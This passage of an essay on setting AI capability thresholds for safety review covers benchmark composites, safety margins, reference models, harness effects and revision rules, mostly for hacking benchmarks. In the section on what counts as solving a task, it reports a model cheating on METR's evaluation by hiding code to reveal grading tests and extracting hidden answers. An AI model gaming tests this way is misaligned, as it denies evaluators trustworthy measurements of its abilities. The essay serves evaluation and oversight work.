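2. Models that took two tests show how much harder one is than the other. Suppose model R solves 80% of an easy test and 50% of a hard one, and the tasks within each test are equally difficult. R's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 1 on the hard test, so the hard test divides the odds by four.
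3. The analyst can now compare models that took different tests. Model S took only the easy test and solved 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. On the hard test its odds should be 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Model T took only the hard test and solved 75%. T therefore has more ability than S, despite its lower score.
4. With real data, no set of abilities and difficulties fits every answer. Software adjusts all of them together until the predictions are as close as possible to the actual results.
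5. The analyst chooses a zero and a unit. This choice is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction.

On CAISI's scale, every additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task should be about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

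The scale of Epoch's index is arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, sets zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande. Even with zero fixed, adding new models or benchmarks and recalculating can change existing scores, so a model could cross a threshold of 160 without being retested. The owner can prevent this by freezing the task difficulties and estimating only the new model's ability.

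A composite also cannot create headroom if all its tests are too easy. In CAISI's formula, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task the model has a 50% chance of solving and 0.0475 for one it has a 95% chance of solving, so an analyst would need about five of the easier tasks to learn as much as from one of the harder ones.

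Item response theory may also not suit AI evaluation at all. It assumes that one underlying ability drives the answers and that, among test-takers of equal ability, success on one task doesn't predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) favours the method but warns that the independence assumption can fail for some AI benchmarks. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI data typically have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and that the models' abilities may be clustered.

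In a more encouraging check, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated task difficulties from 12 models, then re-estimated them with each model left out in turn. The correlation between the original and new estimates never fell below about 0.91. However, most of the benchmarks were mathematics tests, and leaving out one model is a smaller change than adding one much stronger than all 12.

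The biggest problem with an overall index is that it can hide a model's strength in one area. CAISI's index for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives cybersecurity a fifth of the weight, alongside software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so a developer could greatly improve a model's hacking and raise the overall score only modestly. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, is a mild example. CAISI found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Ho and colleagues likewise found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their overall ability predicted.

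A composite of only hacking tests avoids much of this. Epoch AI built one from about fifteen benchmarks, and it showed a clear gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that the nearly saturated tests had obscured. But it mostly measures exploit building, so it would be a poor measure of a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses.

The choice of tests can also change the result. V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and an owner should do the same.

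A threshold tied to one harm should use a benchmark that tests the bottleneck to that harm, with a composite score from the same field as a check. An overall index is better suited to deciding which models need the specialised test.

### Three ways to set the value

The owner could give the test to human experts and use their average score as the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that if novices using a model still do much worse than experts on the key tasks, the model hasn't removed the bottleneck. This threshold is easy to understand, but it assumes danger begins near expert level. A gang might need only half an expert's skill to attack a badly defended hospital.

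The result also depends on which experts take the test. Anthropic tested 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market on a biological sequence design task. It set one mark at their 75th percentile and another at the best person's score. Mythos Preview passed only the lower mark. Good baselines are also expensive. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its hacking tasks and uses estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest.

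An easier option is to use a reference model's score as the threshold. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, so an owner who considered that model safe could review anything that scored higher, provided the exact version and test conditions stayed the same. A lower score would be decent evidence that a new model was no better at building exploits than one already in use. But a higher score wouldn't show that the new model was dangerous, because Opus 4.8 might be far below the dangerous level.

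Irregular bases the value on task difficulty. Testers sort tasks into difficulty levels, run each task several times and calculate the success rate at each level. They choose a fixed rate, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the model's success falls to that rate. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time at level 1, 70% at level 2, 30% at level 3, 6% at level 4 and never at level 5. A straight line between the results for levels 3 and 4 crosses 10% at about 3.8, so the model's capability level is about 3.8.

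A success rate as low as 10% can make sense because an attacker can often try again. If attempts are independent, ten attempts at 10% give a 65% chance of at least one success. A higher rate makes more sense if a failed attempt would alert the defenders. AISI's time horizons similarly fix the success rate, at 80%, and measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information. A second model that succeeded only 60% of the time at level 1 and 40% at level 2, but matched the first from level 3 upwards, would also get 3.8, despite being much less reliable at routine work. The method also needs plenty of tasks at each level, and experts still have to judge which level is dangerous, based on the attack they are worried about. However, they can judge whether "tasks like these would let a gang take over the network" more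 easily than whether "40% would be dangerous". For this reason, difficulty levels seem the best of the three methods when the owner can produce enough tasks.

### The safety margin

Suppose that, by one of these methods, the owner of a 200-task exploit benchmark concludes that a model becomes dangerous when attackers can get it to solve 40% of the tasks. The threshold value should be lower than 40%, because attackers may eventually get more out of the model than the owner's testers did. If the testers fall short by 5 points, a model exactly at the danger level has an expected score of 35%. With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.4 points. To catch such a model 95% of the time, the owner has to go down by another 1.645 standard errors:

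40 − 5 − (1.645 × 3.4) ≈ 29.4, or roughly 30%.

The price of this margin depends on how many harmless models score nearly as well. Suppose the owner tests 100 models. Ten are dangerous and have an expected score of 37%. Twenty are harmless with an expected score of 30%, and the other 70 are harmless with an expected score of 20%. On average, the results would be:

| Threshold value | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models sent to review, out of 90 |
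|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | almost none |
| 35% | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 30% | fewer than 1 | 11 |
| 25% | almost none | 22 |

Lowering the threshold from 40% to 35% is worthwhile, since it catches about five more dangerous models and adds only one or two needless reviews. Lowering it from 35% to 30% adds about four needless reviews for each extra dangerous model caught, and lowering it from 30% to 25% adds more than 70. An owner who considers missing one dangerous model as bad as 20 needless reviews would choose 30% from this table. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to review too many models, because missing a harmful ability has worse consequences than extra testing.

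A longer test would make the choice easier. With 800 tasks, the owner could raise the value to 32%, still catch nearly all the dangerous models, and send about two harmless ones to review instead of 11.

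## Naming the comparison point

The 17.5% in the invented threshold matches a real result. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview 898 known software weaknesses, each with an input that triggers it, and two hours to turn each one into a working attack. The model succeeded on 157, or 17.5%.

The percentage means little to readers who don't know what Mythos Preview can do.

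### What a named model adds

People have used Mythos Preview outside the test, and their reports, though mixed, give a policymaker more to go on than a percentage. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Anthropic refused to release the model to the public and gave access only to a small group of organisations. Epoch AI collected reports from people who used it. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. It found one minor weakness in curl and raised four false alarms.

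Naming the model also lets outsiders check the comparison. Anyone with access to M can run it and the new model on the same test, with the same time limit and harness. If something odd about their setup raises or lowers both scores equally, it won't change which model scores higher.

The owner can also rescore M when the test changes. For example, if removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym left 584, Mythos Preview's 157 successes would rise from 17.5% to 26.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved 120 of the original 898, would go from 13.4% to 20.5%. An owner who had written only "17.5%" would now have to review GPT-5.5, even though the model had not changed. Writing "the rate of Mythos Preview" avoids this, because the owner would then raise the threshold value to 26.9%.

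Switching to a harder version of the test would be more dangerous. Wang and colleagues ran the main test with standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory, switched off. They then switched the defences on and reran the tasks that models had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 tasks, or 5% of the full 898. If the owner moved to this harder version and kept the bare 17.5% threshold, a model could be three times as successful as Mythos Preview and still avoid review.

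### Four kinds of comparison point

An owner can compare new models with a particular model, but M can also be a group of people, the best score on a stated date, or a reference that changes over time, such as the strongest open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training).

| Comparison point | What the owner must specify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
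| Frozen model version | Exact version, safeguards on or off, test conditions, whose test run counts | The developer retires the model or restricts access |
| Human group | Who they are, how many, their time and tools, whether the value is their average or their best | The group is too small, or can't retake a changed test |
| Best score on a stated date | The date, which models count, whether the date applies to the model's release or to the test | Testers later get more out of the old models |
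| Moving reference | Who chooses the model, on which benchmarks, how often, whether the value can fall | Somebody else's release loosens the threshold |

A frozen model is the easiest of these to test again, but its name isn't enough to identify it. Epoch AI found that people had been using "Mythos Preview" for two versions: an early internal one with hacking abilities very close to GPT-5.5's, and the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI on a "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint", which took over one of AISI's simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. Wang and colleagues list an exact version for every model they tested except Mythos Preview. If a threshold were set at Mythos Preview's rate on ExploitGym,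 its owner couldn't tell from the paper which version had achieved that rate.

Most outsiders couldn't rerun Mythos Preview, and ordinary customers couldn't reproduce GPT-5.5's score either. GPT-5.5 was generally available by the end of April (Willison, 2026), but Wang and colleagues tested it through a programme that switches off OpenAI's safety filters for approved researchers. With the filters on, it made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. A customer who reran it as the reference model would score it at zero, and every new model would look at least as capable.

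Reruns can also be expensive. One run of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost $36,428, according to gentic.news. GPT-5.5 cost about a twelfth as much, but "GPT-5.5's rate on ExploitBench" could mean any of several scores: 4.3 points out of 16 (27%) when it worked alone, 5.5 points (34%) in the main comparison, or the 40.7% that the US government's testers measured.

Developers also stop offering old models. An owner who has saved M's result on every task can still recalculate M's score if the benchmark's makers remove faulty tasks, but not if they add new ones. An open-weight reference model avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy, but it may be too weak to mark a dangerous level of ability. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, solved only 4 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks.

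No company can retire a human comparison group, and readers know roughly what a professional security tester does without looking up a model. But one person would need about 45 working weeks to attempt all of ExploitGym at two hours a task, so an owner would probably give a few experts a sample of the tasks. If five experts took the test and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of their average would be 15/√5, or 6.7 points, before counting any luck in the choice of tasks. That is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

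The owner also has to decide whether the experts may use AI. Testing them without it may not reflect how they now work. But if they use it, their scores will rise whenever the models improve, so an owner who repeats the test each year will be changing the reference point without meaning to.

The best score on a stated date can change a lot if the date moves by a few weeks. Among the models that Wang and colleagues tested, the best score for a model public by 1 April 2026 is 6.0%, from GPT-5.4, which solved 54 tasks in a version dated 5 March. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. For 1 May, the best score is 17.5% if Mythos Preview counts, and 13.4% if only generally available models do. If the policy refers to the best score *recorded* by 1 May, there may be none, because the paper came out in May.

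Even after the owner has settled the date, the best score can rise if the test conditions change. Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two, and it was still solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark. The owner should record the score and the test conditions on the day so that the comparison point stays fixed. A fixed score will still become outdated as models improve. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. At that pace, a threshold that only the best models reach today will cover most new models within a year or so.

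### A moving reference in US law

A US export regulation of January 2025 shows how a law can use a moving reference to try to stay current. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer hasn't published) trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule is now defunct, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

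The Bureau didn't want to control closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model. Its reasoning was that a hostile government or terrorist group could simply download the open one, so it would have no incentive to steal anything worse. The exemption worked like this:

1. Find the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how many training operations a developer would need to match that model with the most efficient published methods.
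3. Exempt any closed model that took fewer operations to train.

The limit could "float upwards" whenever somebody published a stronger model, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* put it. So that exporters could rely on the limit, the Bureau specified that it should not decrease when better training methods reduced the number of operations needed to match a given model.

The Bureau used the benchmarks only to choose the reference, not to test the closed model. It then compared training operations, which could give the wrong answer in both directions. Suppose matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations with published methods. A company with better, secret methods might use 2 × 10^26 to train a model that beats the open one, and that model would be exempt. A company that used 4 × 10^26 operations to train a worse model would need a licence. The Bureau called training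 operations "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider alternatives as they became available. An owner who can test the new model directly should compare scores instead.

The Bureau also did not specify the benchmarks or their weights. Exporters could follow its guidance, rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask the Bureau to classify their model. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might dread doing the comparison themselves.

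I think the reasoning about theft is sound if the open model is equally good at the dangerous task, but an aggregate of general benchmarks can't establish that.

A closed model that only equalled the best open one overall could still be far better at hacking, which would make it worth stealing. The reasoning also works less well for safety review thresholds. If the best open-weight model is already dangerous, a rule that exempts everything weaker exempts other dangerous models too. Any company, including one outside US control, could also loosen the rule by publishing a stronger open-weight model.

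### Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5

With Mythos Preview as the comparison point, the obvious model to test is GPT-5.5. It solved 37 fewer ExploitGym tasks, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. The usual formula gives standard errors of about 1.3 points for Mythos Preview's score and 1.1 for GPT-5.5's. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.27² + 1.14²) ≈ 1.7 points,

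and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 7.5 points. Mythos Preview is probably better at tasks of this kind, but the true gap could be very small.

Comparing the models task by task gives a sharper answer. Both models solved 91 of the tasks, so Mythos Preview solved 66 that GPT-5.5 didn't, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview didn't. The other 803 tasks don't separate the models. The standard error of the difference is now

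√(66 + 29 − 37²/898) / 898 ≈ 1.1 points,

which narrows the interval to between 2.0 and 6.2 points. An owner can do this calculation only with M's result on every task, which is another reason to save those results.

The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's success rate runs from about 15% to 20%. On another equally hard test, the same version or a new model with the same ability would have a roughly even chance of scoring below Mythos Preview's threshold.

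These intervals account only for chance, and the two models were tested slightly differently. Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions. AI judges also checked that each successful attack exploited the intended weakness and not an easier one. Two judges checked GPT-5.5's attacks, with humans settling disagreements, but only one, running on Claude, checked Mythos Preview's. In a trial against human experts, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 attacks that had used a different weakness. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. Removing them would reduce the gap by roughly half a point, not enough to change the result.

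### When the order reverses

The overall score hides a reversal within ExploitGym:

| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (20.6%) | 71 (13.7%) |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 (20.5%) | 27 (14.6%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6.2%) | 22 (11.4%) |

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and Wang and colleagues consider success on kernel tasks an especially important sign of advanced ability. No other model they tested solved more than one kernel task. If the owner had set the threshold at Mythos Preview's rate on kernel tasks alone, GPT-5.5 would have crossed it easily. The 5.2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, calculated without the task-by-task results, so the difference could still be due to chance.

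Changing the scoring rule nearly removes the gap. If any successful break-in counts, including those through a different weakness, Mythos Preview has 226 successes and GPT-5.5 has 210, a difference of 1.8 points with a standard error of 2.0. An owner worried about attackers might well prefer this rule, since a criminal can use any weakness that works. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter rule partly because it makes the comparison more controlled.

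GPT-5.5 was also slightly ahead on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Even if all 95 were expert tasks and each model attempted each task once, the standard error of the difference would be over 6 points, so a 2.8-point lead is well within the uncertainty. The Mythos Preview score is also probably from the weaker early version, because AISI published its GPT-5.5 results about two weeks before it reported on the newer version.

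On ExploitBench, by contrast, Mythos Preview scored 9.9 out of 16, well ahead of GPT-5.5's 5.5. GPT-5.5 would therefore count as "as capable as Mythos Preview" on AISI's expert tasks and on kernel exploits, but not on ExploitBench or on ExploitGym as a whole.

### What "as capable as M" can mean

"As capable as M" on one benchmark can mean that a new model succeeds about as often as a specific version of M on tasks like the benchmark's, under the same conditions. This comparison is useful, especially if the benchmark tests the step that currently stops attackers.

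Two models with the same score may be able to do different things. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together solved 186 ExploitGym tasks, but both models solved fewer than half of those. A new model could match Mythos Preview's 157 and still solve dozens of tasks that Mythos Preview couldn't. So crossing the comparison model's rate is a reason to look at which tasks the new model solved, and falling below it doesn't prove that the new model adds no danger.

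A match on one test also doesn't mean that M's record applies to the new model, or the other way round. Epoch AI describes how sceptics made this kind of argument about Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had equalled it on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without a catastrophe, so they concluded that Anthropic must have been exaggerating. But some of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, and others used nearly saturated benchmarks, so the equal scores couldn't show what would happen if Anthropic released the stronger version.

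An owner who wants to use Mythos Preview as the comparison point could rewrite the invented threshold like this:

> Before release, the company reviews any model that solves at least as large a share of ExploitGym's tasks as Claude Mythos Preview, version V, under test conditions C. In May 2026 that share was 157 of 898, or 17.5%. If the tasks or conditions change, the company will rescore version V and publish the new share.

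Readers can use the number to check the rule today and the named version to update it when the test changes. If version V is no longer available by then, the owner will need a replacement, preferably one named in advance.

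## Running the test, calling the result and revising the number

The rule based on Mythos Preview's score still has a blank where "test conditions C" should be. For the run in which the model solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the owner could fill it in like this:

| Condition | What the testers did |
|---|---|
| Model version | "Claude Mythos Preview", no exact version given |
| Harness | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
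| Information and tools | Source code, a working copy of the program, a description of the weakness and an input that triggers it; no patch and no specialist hacking tools |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Budget | Two hours per task |
| Safeguards | Filters off, but any refusals learned in training remain |
| Target's defences | Off |
| Scoring | The model retrieves a secret code from the target, and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended weakness |
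| Who ran the test | Anthropic |

The two published accounts of this run disagree about the instructions. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got an extra file of instructions. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account, says all the models had identical prompts. An owner can avoid this sort of confusion by publishing the conditions once, next to the number.

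Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%, so speed probably affected their scores under the two-hour budget. A company that doubled the speed of its servers would give its model about twice as many steps in two hours, and the score could rise without any change to the model. A token limit avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much an owner can publish. It gives the full prompt, a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, the point at which the model must submit an answer (660,000 tokens) and the version of every software library.

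Models can refuse tasks even with the filters switched off. In the ExploitGym tests, GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23. Some developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing only, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An owner should report which version it tested and how often that version refused.

### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

The harness can matter more than anything else on the list. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

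With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. A model that loses its reasoning between moves presumably has to redo a lot of it. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

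Testers can also choose how much reasoning Astra does. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% on the "low" setting to 62.7% on the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including "none". Astra would have crossed a policy threshold of "50% on ARC-AGI-3" on three of the six settings with the Standard harness and on all six with the Provider Adapter.

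People almost immediately began comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gap. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol did much better when the harness kept its reasoning and compressed its conversations.

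ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. The higher score should usually count for a capability threshold, since attackers can use those features too. The owner then has to set the threshold using the same kind of harness. A threshold of 50% chosen for the Standard harness would be far too low for the Provider Adapter.

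### What counts as solving a task

A tester also has to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tried to measure Sol's time horizon (here, the length of software task it completes half the time). Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

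METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Sol would fall below a 40-hour threshold under the standard method and above it under both alternatives.

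Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removed all of METR's data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The best solution is to fix the loophole in the task and run it again. If there isn't time, the owner should calculate the score with cheating as failure and as success, and review the model if the two scores are on opposite sides of the threshold.

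METR didn't consider any of its three figures robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Outsiders can check the trend, but the judgement also depended on evidence from the company that made the model.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Both sides informally understood that the review was about confidential information, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An account of who ran a test should therefore include who could have blocked its publication.

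Developers who test their own models can at least let someone else check the results. Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, then gave every result and transcript to the benchmark's authors, who verified them.

### Three decision rules

Suppose the owner sets the threshold value at Mythos Preview's 157 solves, or 17.5%, and tests a new model on the same 898 tasks. The owner could review the model if:

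- its score reaches 157;
- the upper confidence bound on its success rate reaches 17.5%, so the test can't rule out that the model is at the threshold;
- the lower confidence bound reaches 17.5%, so the test gives strong evidence that the model is at the threshold or above it.

To get a one-sided 95% upper bound, the owner adds 1.645 standard errors to the score. For a model that solves 140 tasks (15.6%), the standard error is 1.21 points, and the bound is

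15.6 + (1.645 × 1.21) ≈ 17.6%.

Under the upper-bound rule, a model goes to review if it solves at least 140 tasks, because at 139 the bound is still just below the threshold. The lower-bound rule subtracts the same margin instead of adding it, so review starts at 177. Other ways of calculating the bounds change these figures by a task or two.

The choice of rule makes a big difference to models near the threshold:

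| Model's true success rate | Chance of review if the trigger is 157 (score) | 140 (upper bound) | 177 (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 33% | almost none |
| 17.5% | 52% | 94% | 4% |
| 20% | 97% | almost certain | 60% |

With the lower-bound rule, four in ten models with a true rate of 20% would escape review. A shorter test also raises the score that triggers a review. On 100 tasks that score would be 25%, so an owner who wanted fewer reviews could use fewer tasks. With the upper-bound rule, a shorter test lowers the trigger score. On 100 tasks it would be 13%, which gives a developer with a harmless model a reason to run a longer test.

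The upper-bound rule seems best when crossing the threshold triggers a review. If it triggers a ban or a fine, the owner should need stronger evidence, so the lower-bound rule makes more sense. An owner could use both rules, requiring more testing from 140 solves and imposing the ban or fine from 177.

However, an owner shouldn't add the same margin twice. The 30% threshold worked out earlier for a 200-task exploit benchmark is already 1.645 standard errors below a dangerous model's expected score, so the owner should compare a model's plain score with it. The upper-bound rule is for thresholds with no built-in margin, such as a reference model's own score.

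If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, also allowing for the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's score would lower the trigger from 140 to about 132. Comparing the models task by task would raise it again, probably to around 140.

GPT-5.5's 120 solves stay below the threshold under all three rules, because its upper bound is about 15.2%. But if any successful break-in counted, the threshold would be Mythos Preview's 226, and GPT-5.5's 210 would trigger the upper-bound rule.

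### When there are only ten attempts

Some of the most realistic tests are too expensive to run hundreds of times. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. Its estimated success rate is 30%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 60%. That interval accounts only for chance variation between attempts, not for how the model's success rate might differ on another network.

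With a threshold of 30%, the upper-bound rule would trigger after one success in ten attempts, the score rule after three and the lower-bound rule after six. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so the upper-bound rule would cause many false alarms.

Ten attempts aren't enough to compare models reliably either. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times on this network, according to The Decoder. Six successes against three is weak evidence alone, because two versions that each had a 45% chance of success would finish three or more successes apart about a quarter of the time.

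Partial credit gives more information per attempt. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. An owner could set a threshold on the average number of steps if experts could say which step makes an attack dangerous.

### Correcting the test

Benchmarks can contain far more errors than their makers expect. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. When Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June, it put the figure at 42%. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

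Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the ranking of models stayed similar but scores rose across the board. A fixed threshold set on version 1 would therefore have become easier to cross as soon as the new version came out. If the threshold had been tied to a reference model, its owner could have raised it along with the scores.

For example, suppose reference model M solved 60 of a benchmark's 200 tasks, or 30%. The makers then remove 20 faulty tasks and correct the answers to 40 others. If the owner saved M's answers, it can re-mark them, and M needs to redo only tasks whose questions have changed. If M now has 70 right out of 180, the threshold moves from 30% to 39%. If M is no longer available, the owner can estimate the new threshold from other models that have taken both versions. If their odds of success are about 1.5 times higher on the new version, M's 30% becomes about 39%.

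Errors in the analysis can move a score as well. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made the curves too shallow. A strong model solves most of the tasks, and a shallow curve then takes too long to fall to 50%, which exaggerates the horizon. METR (2026) calls the penalty a mistake and says that removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size would take a model from 15 hours to 12, and so from one side of a 14-hour threshold to the other.

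Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours also depends heavily on legitimate choices about the data and analysis. Without the public tasks, it falls to about 7 hours. When METR changed the results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks. A model could therefore drop below a 10-hour threshold and escape review by improving on short tasks. An owner that uses a fitted measure like this should publish the analysis code along with the test conditions, as METR does.

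A benchmark may need a new version even if nothing is wrong with it. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) reports that the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

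The owner should treat better elicitation differently from a correction to the benchmark. Fixing a faulty task changes M's score without changing M's ability, so the threshold should change with the score. But if somebody invents a harness that doubles M's score, attackers can get more out of M than before, and raising the threshold to match would mean accepting more danger. Before raising it, the owner should decide whether M is still safe enough to be the comparison point.

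### A revision procedure

An owner could revise a threshold like this:

1. **Number every version.** A version covers the tasks, test conditions, scoring rule, analysis code and threshold value, and a change to any of them creates a new one. The old version stays available. Epoch AI still offers version 1 of FrontierMath, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still shows results from its original set of tasks.
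2. **Publish the reason on the day of the change,** with the number of tasks affected and the reference model's score before and after. METR's public log covers the March correction in one line, and its full explanation came 17 days later.
3. **Apply the new version to every model already tested,** including those that passed. A correction might show that one of them should have gone to review.
4. **Set a review date.** Three months seems about right for hacking benchmarks. Willison gives later ExploitGym scores of 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for Astra, so a 17.5% threshold from May 2026 soon stopped separating the leading models. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests treating a test result as valid for a limited time, because people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release.
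5. **Don't raise the value for a model once its result is known.** A higher value applies only to models that the owner hasn't started testing.

The last rule stops an owner from changing the threshold just so that a valuable model doesn't cross it. But the old threshold might have been wrong.

Correcting some mistakes raises the threshold percentage without raising the level of ability it represents. In the earlier example, removing ExploitGym's impossible tasks raised the threshold from 17.5% to 26.9%. The score of a new model that solved 160 tasks would also rise, from 17.8% to 27.4%, so the model would still go to review. The rule should therefore forbid raising the level of ability required for review, not the percentage.

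A correction that changes the outcome is a harder case. The owner might find that the AI judge wrongly rejected 13 of Mythos Preview's attacks but made no mistakes about the new model's. The reference score should then have been 170, which is above the new model's 160. The rule would still send the new model to review, even though the owner now knows that it scored below the correct threshold.

That is a real drawback, but the rule is worth keeping if it leads only to a week or two of review. Owners are much more likely to look for mistakes after a result they dislike. With an error rate like FrontierMath's, anyone who searched hard enough would find some real faults, and would probably stop once they had found enough to clear the model. The 13 mistakes could all be real while others that favoured the new model went unnoticed. The owner can present the evidence during the review, which may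 shorten it, and use the corrected value for the next model.

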